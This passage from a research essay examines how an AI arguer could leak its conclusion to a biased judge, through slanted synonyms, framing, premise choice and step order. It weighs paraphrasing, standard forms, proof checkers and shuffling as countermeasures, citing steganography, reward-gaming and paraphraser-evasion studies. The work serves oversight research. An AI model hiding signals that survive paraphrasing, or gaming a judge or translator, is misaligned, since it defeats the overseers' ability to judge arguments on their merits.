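For example, a 4-bit string recovered half the time counts as 1.05 bits. With n = 1 and f = 0.7, the formula gives 0.119 bits, the figure for "gave" and "took" in the high-street example.

Paraphrasing nearly always cut the hidden information to less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Only the methods that damaged the answers most got more than 1 bit through.

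Roger and Greenblatt tried two kinds of rewording. Plain rewording kept all of the meaning. Context-aware rewording also used the question and kept only what was relevant to answering it. Their limit of 3 bits per kilobyte assumes context-aware rewording and a penalty for answers that look abnormal. For an argument, a context-aware paraphraser could be given a claim and the items beneath it, and drop anything irrelevant to whether the claim follows.

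How much rewording lowered quality depended on the kind of text. On AlpacaEval, which scores answers by how often GPT-4 prefers them to a reference answer, rewording lowered the score by 8%. On the math problems, GPT-3.5-Turbo's context-aware rewordings kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo's own answers. They also scored higher than new reasoning that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote for GPT-4's final answers, so the paraphraser was preserving GPT-4's good reasoning, not just substituting its own.

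### What the limit means for a single step

A kilobyte is about 1,000 characters of English, so under a limit of 3 bits per kilobyte, a 300-character step could still carry up to 0.9 bits on average, nearly all of the one bit in a for-or-against conclusion. A judge who could use all 0.9 bits would guess the side correctly about 99% of the time, and 0.3 bits would be enough for 81%. In the high-street example, rewording reduced the judge's accuracy to 54%. To guarantee that a judge does no better than that on a 300-character step, the limit would have to be about 0.015 bits per kilobyte, or 200 times lower.

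The limit is much more useful against hidden reasoning, the danger Roger and Greenblatt had in mind, than against hints. A model that reasons this way has to store intermediate results in the text and read them back. If a paraphraser rewords the text every few paragraphs, only one or two bits of hidden information survive each time, which is too little for a long calculation. A hint needs no calculation, because the arguer knows the conclusion from the start.

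The 0.9 bits are an upper limit, and a real arguer might leak far less. The programs that hid and recovered the strings used a prearranged method, whereas a frozen judge picks up only the cues it already responds to.

The limit could also be too low. Roger and Greenblatt assumed that the paraphraser would be trained after the writer's training had finished, so they left out methods that exploit one paraphraser's weaknesses. An arguer that trains with a fixed paraphraser could find such weaknesses.

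The hidden strings were also random, so the limit doesn't cover content leakage. Roger and Greenblatt mention that when a writer illustrates an abstract idea with an example, the choice of example can carry information, but the paraphraser may be too weak to substitute a different example. An arguer will tend to pick examples that favor its side, and the reworded step will still contain them.

### Models trained on reworded reasoning

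Researchers have also tested whether models come to depend on wording when nobody trains them to. A 2025 experiment used an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which writes out its thinking on a "scratchpad" before it answers. The researchers collected 10,000 scratchpads that had led to correct answers on math problems and had an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reword them. They then trained one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model on the originals and another on the reworded versions. If the reasoning had relied on information hidden in the wording, the second copy should have done worse.

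The two copies were almost equally accurate on a standard set of math problems. Accuracy was slightly lower when the paraphraser reworded the scratchpads in separate chunks, which made their style less consistent. A paraphraser that rewords an argument one step at a time would also have trouble keeping the style consistent. Copies that trained on empty scratchpads, or on counting from 1 to 3,000 before answering, did poorly, so the models needed the reasoning itself.

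Anthropic repeated the test in 2026 with an early version of a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. The new test used 9,000 math transcripts, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the paraphraser, and performance was again very similar.

These results suggest that ordinary training on math doesn't make a model rely on wording that a paraphraser would remove. Arguers therefore probably don't start out with a secret code, which is mildly reassuring. But the test measures whether wording helps the model solve problems. A model could use slanted words like "gave" throughout and still pass, because those words don't help it solve equations. The training also gave the model no incentive to persuade a judge who preferred one conclusion.

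Anwar and colleagues raise the more basic objection that similar performance after paraphrasing has two possible explanations. The wording may have carried no extra information, or it may have carried some that the paraphraser preserved. A drop in performance would also be ambiguous, because the paraphraser might have damaged the reasoning.

### Signals that survive rewording

Anwar and colleagues tested how often a paraphraser leaves a signal in place. They trained a model to write summaries of loan applications that secretly indicated the applicant's nationality, which determined the loan decision in this artificial dataset. The same model also learned to predict the decision from a summary. A reader with only the financial information would predict the decision correctly about 70% of the time.

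They tried six kinds of signal and two sets of instructions for the paraphraser. The mild instructions were an adaptation of those from the 2025 scratchpad test. The aggressive ones told the paraphraser to disrupt anything that might carry a hidden message, including word choice and sentence structure. The table shows how often the trained model predicted the decision correctly:

| Signal | Original | Mild rewording | Aggressive rewording |
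|---|---|---|---|
| Style of headings | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Style of lists | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| Choice between two synonyms | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive voice | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Invented risk factors | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Favorable or unfavorable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The mild paraphraser removed only one of the six signals, the choice between active and passive voice. Anwar and colleagues planted these signals deliberately, and they point out that signals that develop during training may be less clear-cut and easier to remove. The experiment therefore shows that paraphrasing can fail, but it doesn't measure how often it would.

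The synonyms are the closest match to "gave" and "took". Under aggressive rewording, accuracy fell to 38%, which is below chance. The paraphraser was told to change the wording, so it may have often replaced each synonym with the other, which would reverse the signal without erasing it.

In the high-street example, if the paraphraser swaps "gave" and "took" half the time, the judge can learn nothing about the conclusion from which word appears. If it swaps them every time, the judge sees "gave" in 30% of arguments for the closure and 70% of arguments against it, so the wording still carries 0.119 bits. An arguer in training would learn to write "took" so that the judge sees "gave". A paraphraser removes a cue only if its choice of words doesn't depend on the arguer's, which is the aim of fixed standard forms.

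The bottom row of the table is more worrying because the signal remained intact after both kinds of rewording. The model would describe an applicant's education as a sign of ability in one case and of being overqualified in another, and a paraphraser told to preserve the meaning keeps that judgment as part of it. An arguer could do the same with the street, such as by calling an extra minute for ambulances "only a minute" or "a full minute". In practice, the line between wording and meaning depends on the paraphraser, and a cautious one will preserve much of the framing as meaning.

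More specific instructions to the paraphraser might help. Zhou and May (2026) found in *Conceptual Steganography* that information carried by the kind of reasoning in a step survives rewording better than information carried by words. They also found that a paraphraser removes much of this reasoning-based information when told which kind of reasoning to flatten. An overseer could likewise tell a paraphraser to remove evaluations that the evidence doesn't support, though this risks removing part of the argument.

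### Comparing two readers

Anwar and colleagues' own test for hidden messages, the steganographic gap, doesn't depend on a paraphraser. If I_rec is the gain in accuracy that a text gives a reader who may know a code, and I_sen the gain it gives a trusted outsider of similar ability, the normalized gap is

1 − I_sen / I_rec.

A gap of 0 means both readers gain equally, and a gap of 1 means only the reader who may know the code gains anything. In one experiment, a model learned to track coin flips using code words for heads and tails. Reading its own reasoning raised the model's accuracy by 52 percentage points. A model that hadn't learned the code words gained only about 4 points from the same text, which makes the gap 0.92.

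They then trained a small model to reword this reasoning. It received a reward for shrinking the gap and a penalty when the rewording changed the answer of the model that knew the code. This paraphraser nearly eliminated the gap, but one trained without the reward for shrinking it did not.

The trained paraphraser succeeded mainly by making the text more useful to the outsider, in effect translating the code into plain language. This is ideal for monitoring a model's reasoning but wrong for conclusion-blind judging because, like the decryption in Xu and colleagues' example, it could make a faint hint readable to every judge. A paraphraser for arguments should instead be rewarded when neither reader can guess the conclusion, and penalized if the rewording changes how a trusted judge rates the soundness of a step.

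Giving the outsider more time to reason also shrank the gap, because it worked out more of the code words. A judge that reasons at length before scoring may therefore be better at both finding errors and picking up hints.

A hint that any judge can read produces no gap between the trained model's accuracy and an outsider's. Anwar and colleagues trained another model to write summaries of loan applications that were negative about applicants of one nationality and positive about those of another, without naming the nationality. From these summaries, both the trained model and an untrained outsider predicted the loan decision correctly about 88% of the time, so the gap wasn't positive even though the tone gave away the decision.

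The words "gave" and "took" work in the same way, so a small gap between how well the readers guess the conclusion is little evidence of whether an arguer is leaking it. An overseer also has to look at how well each reader guesses. This undermines the reason for choosing a weak paraphraser too, because a weak model may be unable to read a code but can recognize a positive tone and will often reproduce it.

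Whether a test finds a leak also depends on the question it asks. When Anwar and colleagues asked the same two models to identify the applicant's nationality, the summary helped neither of them, so a test for nationality alone would have found no leak. A test on arguments should therefore ask readers both what they think the conclusion is and whether they would like it, since their liking for it is what affects the score.

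### An arguer that trains against the paraphraser

An overseer can use the paraphraser during training, so that the arguer's reward depends on the reworded steps, or add it only afterward. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) discusses this choice for reasoning models. Rewording during training encourages a model to keep its language readable, because performance will drop if the paraphraser can't understand the text and garbles it. But the model might also learn to hide information in ways that survive paraphrasing. The paper cites an experiment in which two models trained against a paraphraser still communicated secretly.

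The high-street figures illustrate the risk for arguers. A paraphraser that swaps "gave" and "took" 40% of the time cuts the advantage of "gave" from 0.08 to 0.016. A second hint that starts out just as strong but that the paraphraser never changes, such as a phrase inside a quotation, would keep the full 0.08. Under the formula for what training reinforces, an arguer that starts out using each hint half the time would use "gave" 69% of the time and the untouched hint 98% of the time after training with β = 50.

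Training would thus shift the leakage toward whatever the paraphraser leaves alone, which is another reason to test on text written after training.

The *Roadmap* suggests training without the paraphraser and adding it only at deployment, or training with one paraphraser and then switching to a very different one. Both approaches should disrupt hints that depend on how one paraphraser rewords text, but would do little about hints that nearly every paraphraser preserves. An arguer trained without a paraphraser would also be fully exposed to the judge's bias, and might learn to rely on hints instead of sound steps. This failure would be fairly safe, because the judge is more likely to notice weak steps once the paraphraser removes the hints.

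The paraphraser shouldn't be trained on the judge's scores, because it would then have the same incentive as the arguer to hint at the conclusion. It wouldn't be shown the conclusion, but it could often guess it from the content of a step and add a hint through its wording. *Robust Multi-bit Text Watermark with LLM-based Paraphrasers* (2024) shows that paraphrasers can be trained together with a decoder to hide a message in their choice of words.

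### The paraphraser's own slant

A paraphraser can change how a judge sees an argument even when it has no incentive to do so. Anwar and colleagues found that their aggressive paraphraser damaged the meaning of 16% of the summaries, compared with 3% for their mild one. The aggressive paraphraser replaced "$11,457" with "more than $11,000", and in one case it turned annual expenses into monthly ones, a factor-of-12 error.

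Aggressive rewording also biased the reader toward accepting applications. On 2,000 summaries with no hidden signal, it raised the reader's accuracy from 71% to 74% on applications that should have been accepted, but lowered it from 67% to 59% on those that should have been rejected. Anwar and colleagues think this happened because vague language hid the details that counted against an applicant. A paraphraser could similarly make unsound steps look sound by blurring the figure that shows a claim doesn't follow.

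Other research has also found that rewriting can slant a text, though not always in the same direction. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) examines language models' revisions of argumentative essays about self-driving cars. The models used 37–54% more positive language and 17–53% more language associated with trust, whereas human revisers changed little. In one example, the model removed a mention of the drawbacks. Such an edit would do little harm to an essay in favor of self-driving cars but could remove the main point of an essay against them. The models also used 24–38% more negative language, so the essays became more emotional overall, not only more positive.

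*CLEAR* (2025) studied models that rewrite arguments to improve them. The model it examined for tone tended to make texts more neutral, which would help hide the arguer's side. But the rewritten arguments were shorter and contained far fewer premises. If a rewrite drops a premise, a modular judge may no longer be able to tell whether the claim follows.

Models can also change how reasoning is expressed. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) reports that when language models rewrote personal stories, they replaced explicit reasoning with more compressed and abstract interpretation. Stories differ from arguments, but a paraphraser that did this to an argument step would remove the reasoning the judge needs to check.

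An automatic check for similar meaning won't reliably catch these changes. *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025) found that many paraphrases with high similarity scores had shifted in sentiment. In one example, a sentiment analyzer rated the original text mostly negative and the paraphrase slightly positive.

An overseer could measure the paraphraser's slant by having it reword matched arguments for and against the same conclusions, then comparing how much the judge's scores change on each side. If one side gains more than the other, the paraphraser has added a bias, even if nobody can guess the conclusion from the reworded steps.

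A bias in wording can do harm even when it affects both sides equally. If a paraphraser always wrote "gave", the word would reveal nothing about the conclusion. But a frozen judge that favors the sense of closure the word conveys would still score those steps too high, just as it would if arguers on both sides learned to use the word.

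## Standard forms and shuffled order as countermeasures

A paraphraser lets hints through because its choice of words still depends on the arguer's. Canonicalization is meant to remove this dependence by rewriting every step in a fixed standard form, so that equivalent steps become identical. The judge would read "The trial closed 900 metres of street to cars" whether the arguer wrote "gave" or "took".

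### One text for every wording

Let κ be the map that turns the arguer's wording W into the text K = κ(W) that the judge reads. A perfect map gives the same text to all wordings with the same meaning M, and different texts to different meanings. K then depends only on M, so

I(C; K | M) = 0,

which means that there is no wording leakage. But the judge can also recover M from K, so

I(C; K) = I(C; M),

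and all the content leakage remains. A map could reduce content leakage only by merging different claims. If it turned every step into "Buses exist", it would leak nothing, but there would also be nothing left to judge.

If every wording of a claim is converted to the same standard sentence, each wording earns the same score, even from a frozen judge who overreacts to "gave", so training does not favor one wording over another. The standard sentence still has to avoid slanted words like "gave", just as a paraphrase does.

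In practice, a translator into standard forms will make mistakes. If it leaves the arguer's word in place 10% of the time and otherwise produces the standard sentence, the information in "gave" and "took" falls from 0.119 to 0.012 bits, and the average gap in score between them falls from 0.08 to 0.008. That is half the gap left by the paraphraser that swapped the words 40% of the time. Training would still favor whatever phrases the translator misses, as it would with a paraphraser.

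Logical equivalence is too broad a test of whether two texts have the same meaning. Any two theorems that follow from the same axioms are equivalent given those axioms, so a map that merged equivalent statements would give every theorem the same text. No program could compute such a map for logic in general, because it would provide a way to decide whether an arbitrary formula of first-order logic is always true. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this. Practical maps can only merge texts that differ in more limited ways, such as the choice of synonyms, active or passive voice, and the order of items joined by "and".

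### From a template to a proof checker

Take one step from the argument for the closure:

> The trial gave 900 metres of street to people on foot, and buses ran three minutes faster. So the closure sped up the buses.

A fixed template for claims about causes might turn it into this:

> Change: 900 metres of street closed to cars. Outcome: bus journey time, −3 minutes. Claim: the change caused the outcome.

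The template removes hedges as well as the word "gave". "The closure may have sped up the buses" would come out the same as the unhedged claim unless the template included a slot for confidence. An explanation, such as "buses no longer waited behind parked cars", would also be lost unless the arguer made it a separate step.

A logical form is stricter. With ∧ for "and" and ⊢ for "it follows that", the step becomes

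Closed ∧ Faster ⊢ Caused.

This doesn't follow, since something else could have sped up the buses. To make it valid, the arguer has to add both that nothing else relevant changed and that if the street closed, buses got faster and nothing else changed, then the closure was the cause. Stating these assumptions helps the judge, but the logical form doesn't show how strongly a step supports its conclusion. Most steps in a policy argument make a claim likely without guaranteeing it, and logic can represent such a step only as a valid inference from a doubtful premise.

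In a formal proof language such as Lean, a program checks the inference:

```
example (Closed Faster Other Caused : Prop)
  (rule : Closed ∧ Faster ∧ ¬Other → Caused)
  (a : Closed) (b : Faster) (c : ¬Other) : Caused :=
  rule ⟨a, b, c⟩
```

The second and third lines list the premises, and the last combines them into a proof. Views about street closures can't bias the program, so λ is zero for this part of the work. However, the program accepts every premise without checking it, including the claim that nothing else changed. Judges still have to assess the premises, which is little work in mathematics but includes nearly everything people disagree about in a policy argument.

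Symbol names can also reveal the conclusion. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models translate text into logic, points out that a formula with names like "Cube" and "LeftOf" is logically identical to one with "P₁" and "R". The names only hint at what the symbols mean. An arguer could hint at the conclusion by writing "GivenToWalkers" instead of "Closed", and replacing every name with a neutral letter would remove the hint.

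Renaming the symbols hides even the content from anyone who checks only the inference, because validity doesn't depend on what the symbols stand for. But a judge deciding whether "Faster" is true must read its definition, and an arguer who writes the definitions can slant them.

It would therefore be better for the overseer to write the definitions before either side argues. This also settles which translation to use when a sentence allows several. Brunello and colleagues give three translations of "Every student passed some exam." One treats passing as a relation between a student and an exam, another treats it as a single property of the student, and the third includes grades. Without further context there is no principled reason to prefer one, but only the version with grades can support a conclusion about grades.

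### How reliably models translate arguments

Brunello and colleagues conclude that the best reasoning models translate sentences into logic well when given the vocabulary. Results conflict when no vocabulary is given, partly because researchers have tested different versions of the task.

Canonicalization depends on whether two wordings of the same claim produce the same formal statement. Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026), in *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, tested this with mathematical theorems. They applied fixed rules that each change one feature of the wording, such as replacing "if … then" with "whenever", and had models translate both versions into Lean. For four OpenAI models, the two outputs were equivalent in only 19–56% of cases, mostly because at least one output wasn't valid Lean code. When both were valid, they were nearly identical.

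The exact percentages are doubtful. The study counts invalid outputs as non-equivalent, and by its own totals both outputs were valid in only 7–21% of pairs, so no more than that share should count as equivalent. The pattern is still encouraging for an overseer because invalid code is easy to notice. If the overseer rejects steps that don't translate, training will push the arguer toward plain, conventional wording.

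A translation that runs but has the wrong meaning is more dangerous. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took 12,784 steps from correct solutions to math problems and had a model invalidate each one with a small change. Eight translators then put both versions into Lean, and a separate program tried to prove or refute the results.

Many translators turned invalid steps into provable statements. Cornish and colleagues call this silent correction. One translator, for example, treated x as a whole number instead of a real number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premises became impossible, and anything follows from impossible premises. Four small models trained for translation made silent corrections more often than four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the small models, the one that handled valid steps best was also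 the most prone to silent correction.

Cornish and colleagues think this is a side effect of training translators to produce correct proofs. Training them this way is the same mistake as rewarding a paraphraser with the judge's scores. An arguer that trained with such a translator could submit unsound steps and let the translator repair them. An overseer can test for this in the same way, by deliberately making some sound steps unsound and checking that they remain unsound after translation.

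Checking translations directly is harder. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to find places where a formal statement departs from the original. The best, GPT-6 Astra, had an F1 of 47.8% and found every defect in only 4.5% of the statements that had two or more.

Ambiguous wording in everyday arguments adds further difficulties. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes that even a word like "positive" is ambiguous, because people sometimes use it to include zero. "Raised their sales" is more ambiguous, since the increase could be measured before or after inflation, and against the previous year or against shops on other streets.

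*ReviewScore* (2025) describes a system that has had some success with informal arguments. It rebuilds criticisms from peer reviews as premises and a conclusion. A model translates each argument into logic, and a solver checks whether the conclusion follows. The model then translates valid versions back into plain sentences, which gives human judges a standard form they can read. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, all the rebuilt arguments were valid, and people rated their faithfulness at 4.5 out of 5 on average.

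But a system that aims for valid arguments can also make a bad argument valid by adding a premise that its author never stated. The instructions for a validity test in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) guard against this at the translation stage. The model must formalize an argument even if it may be invalid, turn each premise into exactly one formula, and not add, remove, merge or reorder premises. An overseer could use the same rules.

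### What the arguer still chooses

Even with a perfect standard form, the arguer still chooses which premises to use. Suppose 90% of arguments for the closure include a step about faster buses, compared with 40% of arguments against it. A judge who reads that step in its standard form can still be 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4) = 69% sure that the argument is for the closure, close to the 70% from the word "gave".

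*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) observes that speakers sometimes leave premises unstated because they don't want anyone to examine them. In the bus example, the arguer would prefer not to state the premise that nothing else changed during the trial. A template can make the arguer address it by including a slot for other changes that might have affected bus times.

The arguer also chooses among true claims that aren't equivalent. For example, it can be true that four shops in ten raised their sales, that the average shop's sales fell by 1%, and that total sales rose by 2%, if the larger shops did better. A standard form has to keep these claims distinct because they support different conclusions. A choice among eight such claims could carry up to three bits, and one bit is enough to reveal which side the arguer is on.

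Standard forms don't set how much goes into one step either, and policies in training have already gained reward by splitting and merging steps. Limiting each template to a single inference would help.

An overseer could go further by listing in advance the outcomes that both arguments must cover, such as bus times, ambulance times and total shop sales. Both sides would then submit many identical steps, and each could be judged once, with the same score used for both sides. A judge who likes the closure might still overrate the step about buses, but that would benefit both arguments. However, the list may leave out something important that only the arguer has noticed.

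### Argument networks and contradictory conclusions

The argument-networks post makes standard forms part of how a system scores arguments. Barstad, who wrote the post, describes the goal in *Tor Okland Barstad's Shortform* as "proof-like" argumentation. Each type of argument would have only one permitted presentation. For example, one template says that X is an A, that every A is a B, and that X is therefore a B. The arguer can fill in only the names that replace X, A and B.

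The post recommends using few templates, making each as restrictive as possible, and tying none to a narrow topic. The last rule also helps against leakage, because a template that only one side needed would reveal the side.

A scoring rule fails the post's test if it gives high scores to arguments for both "x" and "not x". Barstad calls this wiggle room. A rule that gave high scores only to arguments with true conclusions could never do this, so a high score can mean that the conclusion is true only if the rule passes the test.

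The weakest-link rule can fail this test even when every judge is right, because it doesn't justify much confidence in long arguments. Suppose two opposing arguments each have ten steps, every step has a 90% chance of being sound, and the pass mark is 80%. Both arguments pass, but if the steps are independent, each argument has only a 35% chance of being sound throughout.

Passing the test isn't sufficient, because a rule can avoid contradictions by consistently favoring wrong conclusions, as Barstad acknowledges. Suppose a rule accepts arguments for only one answer to each of ten yes-or-no questions. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to choose the answers. All of them pass the test, but only one is right about every question. A rule that does contradict itself can also pass if the search isn't good enough to find the contradiction.

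The post tries to limit favoritism by restricting how AI systems may build scoring rules. The part of a rule that scores a single piece of an argument might receive only the piece's template and how reviewers would probably answer a fixed set of questions about it, not the text itself. Other systems then look for two permitted rules that each pass the test but accept opposite conclusions. If they find such a pair, the restrictions still allow favoritism.

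This stronger test can miss a bias that all the reviewers share. An overseer of conclusion-blind judges could run a simpler version by giving the same steps to judges who lean toward the closure and to judges who lean against it. If the winning side depends on which group is judging, either the steps reveal the conclusion or the judges are reacting to the claims themselves.

According to the post, low wiggle room may be achievable in mathematics and computer science but hard to achieve elsewhere. Stricter rules would also reduce what the post calls reach, the range of claims for which anyone can build a high-scoring argument. The claim about the street closure could easily fall outside that range.

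### What the order of steps can carry

Ten steps can appear in 10! = 3,628,800 different orders, so an arguer who chooses the order freely can use it to convey log₂ 3,628,800 ≈ 21.8 bits. A judge who sees only one step receives none of this information, so shuffling the steps can help only with judges who see several, such as someone who checks that the argument fits together.

Shuffling the premises inside a step can also help. Two premises have two possible orders, so their order can carry one bit of information. If a program shuffles them at random, their order carries no information about the conclusion. Sorting them alphabetically does the same, provided the program sorts the standard forms. If it sorted the arguer's own sentences, the arguer could control a premise's position by choosing its first word. But sorting always puts the same premise first, so if judges give more weight to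 whatever comes first, random order is fairer over many judgments.

Shuffled steps often still show their original order. Numbers like "step 3" reveal it directly, and a step that begins "They also ran more often" must have followed one about buses. The overseer can replace pronouns with nouns and step numbers with random labels.

Dependencies between steps remain after shuffling, because a claim usually comes after the claims that support it. But order can hint at the conclusion only where the arguer can choose it. A single chain of ten steps has only one logical order, so its order carries no information. Two separate chains of five steps can be interleaved in 10! / (5! × 5!) = 252 ways, so the choice of order can carry up to 8.0 bits. If the steps are shuffled, a reader can reconstruct both chains without learning which of the 252 orders the arguer used.

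Someone who reads all the steps will usually work out the conclusion anyway. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) tested whether models could still extract the answers from models' reasoning after its lines were shuffled. On a set of difficult science questions, two large models did exactly as well as they had with the lines in order. DeepSeek-V3.1 got about 90% of the answers right on a set of contest math problems even when all the words were shuffled across the whole text.

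### Whether order changes judgments

The best-known evidence that order affects models is from Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*. Models had to write proofs from a list of rules like "If A, then B." The table shows accuracy on problems that required 12 rules:

| Model | Rules in proof order | Rules in unrelated order | Rules in reverse order |
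|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5% | 82.0% | 84.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 65.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Chen and colleagues also reordered the sentences in 220 school math problems, and GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%. The drop probably overstates the usual effect of reordering, because they looked for orders that made a model fail.

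Newer models seem less sensitive to the order of statements. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models lists of who stands in front of whom and asked about the two people at the ends. Reshuffling the list changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 percentage points. However, the lists were already in random order, so the experiment doesn't show whether a logical order would have helped.

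Wording mattered more. Rewriting "in front of" statements as equivalent "behind" statements lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5. A standard form that always used the same relation would remove this difference. Explicit reasoning also helped. Without it, GPT-5.4 scored 77% on the original lists and 83% on the rewritten ones. At high reasoning effort, it scored over 99% on both. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that the order of conflicting evidence generally affects reasoning models less than other models.

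These models were solving problems, not scoring someone else's argument. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models as judges of legal disputes. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11–58% of trials, depending on the model.

The order of premises can matter even within a single step. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested inferences from two premises, a general rule and a specific fact. On one type of inference, putting the specific fact first raised Code Llama 13B's accuracy from 0% to about 80% but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that reversing the premises made most models less likely to commit certain fallacies, an effect also seen in people. An arguer who controls the order could therefore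 make an unsound step look better without revealing its conclusion.

One remedy is to judge the same material in several orders and combine the results. In *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), judges had to pick the most factual of several answers. Combining seven orders raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 86.0% to 91.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 86.3% to 89.7%. Some of this gain may come from running the judge seven times rather than from varying the order. *Predictable Compression Failures* (2025) also reports gains from averaging a judge's probabilities over different orders of the evidence.

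Taking a majority vote over several orders of a batch doesn't remove the influence of the other items in it. *Judged in Company* (2026) compares verdicts on items judged alone with verdicts on the same items judged in batches. Across models and tasks, 11.2–19.7% of verdicts differed when the judge saw the batch in one order, and 9.1–18.6% still differed with a majority vote over nine orders. Most of the effect therefore came from which items were in the batch rather than their order. This is a good reason to show each judge only one step.

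A judge whose verdicts don't change with order may still notice the order. In *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Tao (2026) gave 16 small models the same problems with the rules in 50 different orders. The models that answered more accurately tended to represent the orders more distinctly in their internal activations. The correlation was 0.86 in the easiest setting and 0.62 in the hardest, where it was inconclusive after accounting for model size. To learn whether order leaks the conclusion, an overseer has to ask judges to guess the conclusion, not just check that their scores stay the same.

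### The measures combined

We can now follow the step about buses through all the measures. Suppose "gave" appears in 70% of arguments for the closure and 30% of those against it, and the premise about the street comes before the one about buses in 60% and 40%. As before, 90% and 40% include the step at all. If these hints are independent, a judge who reads the arguer's own version has odds of

(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.6 / 0.4) × (0.9 / 0.4) = 7.9 to 1

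that the argument is for the closure. Each measure reduces one of the factors. The bonus below is what a judge who likes the closure adds to the step's score, with λ = 0.2 as before:

| What reaches the judge | Confidence that the argument is for the closure | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Arguer's own version | 89% | 0.177 |
| Paraphrase that still says "gave" | 80% | 0.160 |
| Standard form, premises in the arguer's order | 77% | 0.154 |
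| Standard form, premises shuffled | 69% | 0.138 |
| Standard form, premises shuffled, step required of both sides | 50% | 0.100 |

In this example, the paraphraser swaps "gave" and "took" 40% of the time, and the judge knows this. A frozen judge who didn't know about the swaps would still be 89% confident after reading "gave". A perfect standard form makes the paraphraser unnecessary for this step, but paraphrasing is still useful for steps that no template fits.

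In this example, requiring both sides to include the step makes the largest difference, because it removes a content hint that rewording and shuffling leave in place. It works only for steps that both sides can be made to include. Further up the tree, where someone has to weigh faster buses against slower ambulances, the two arguments must make different claims.
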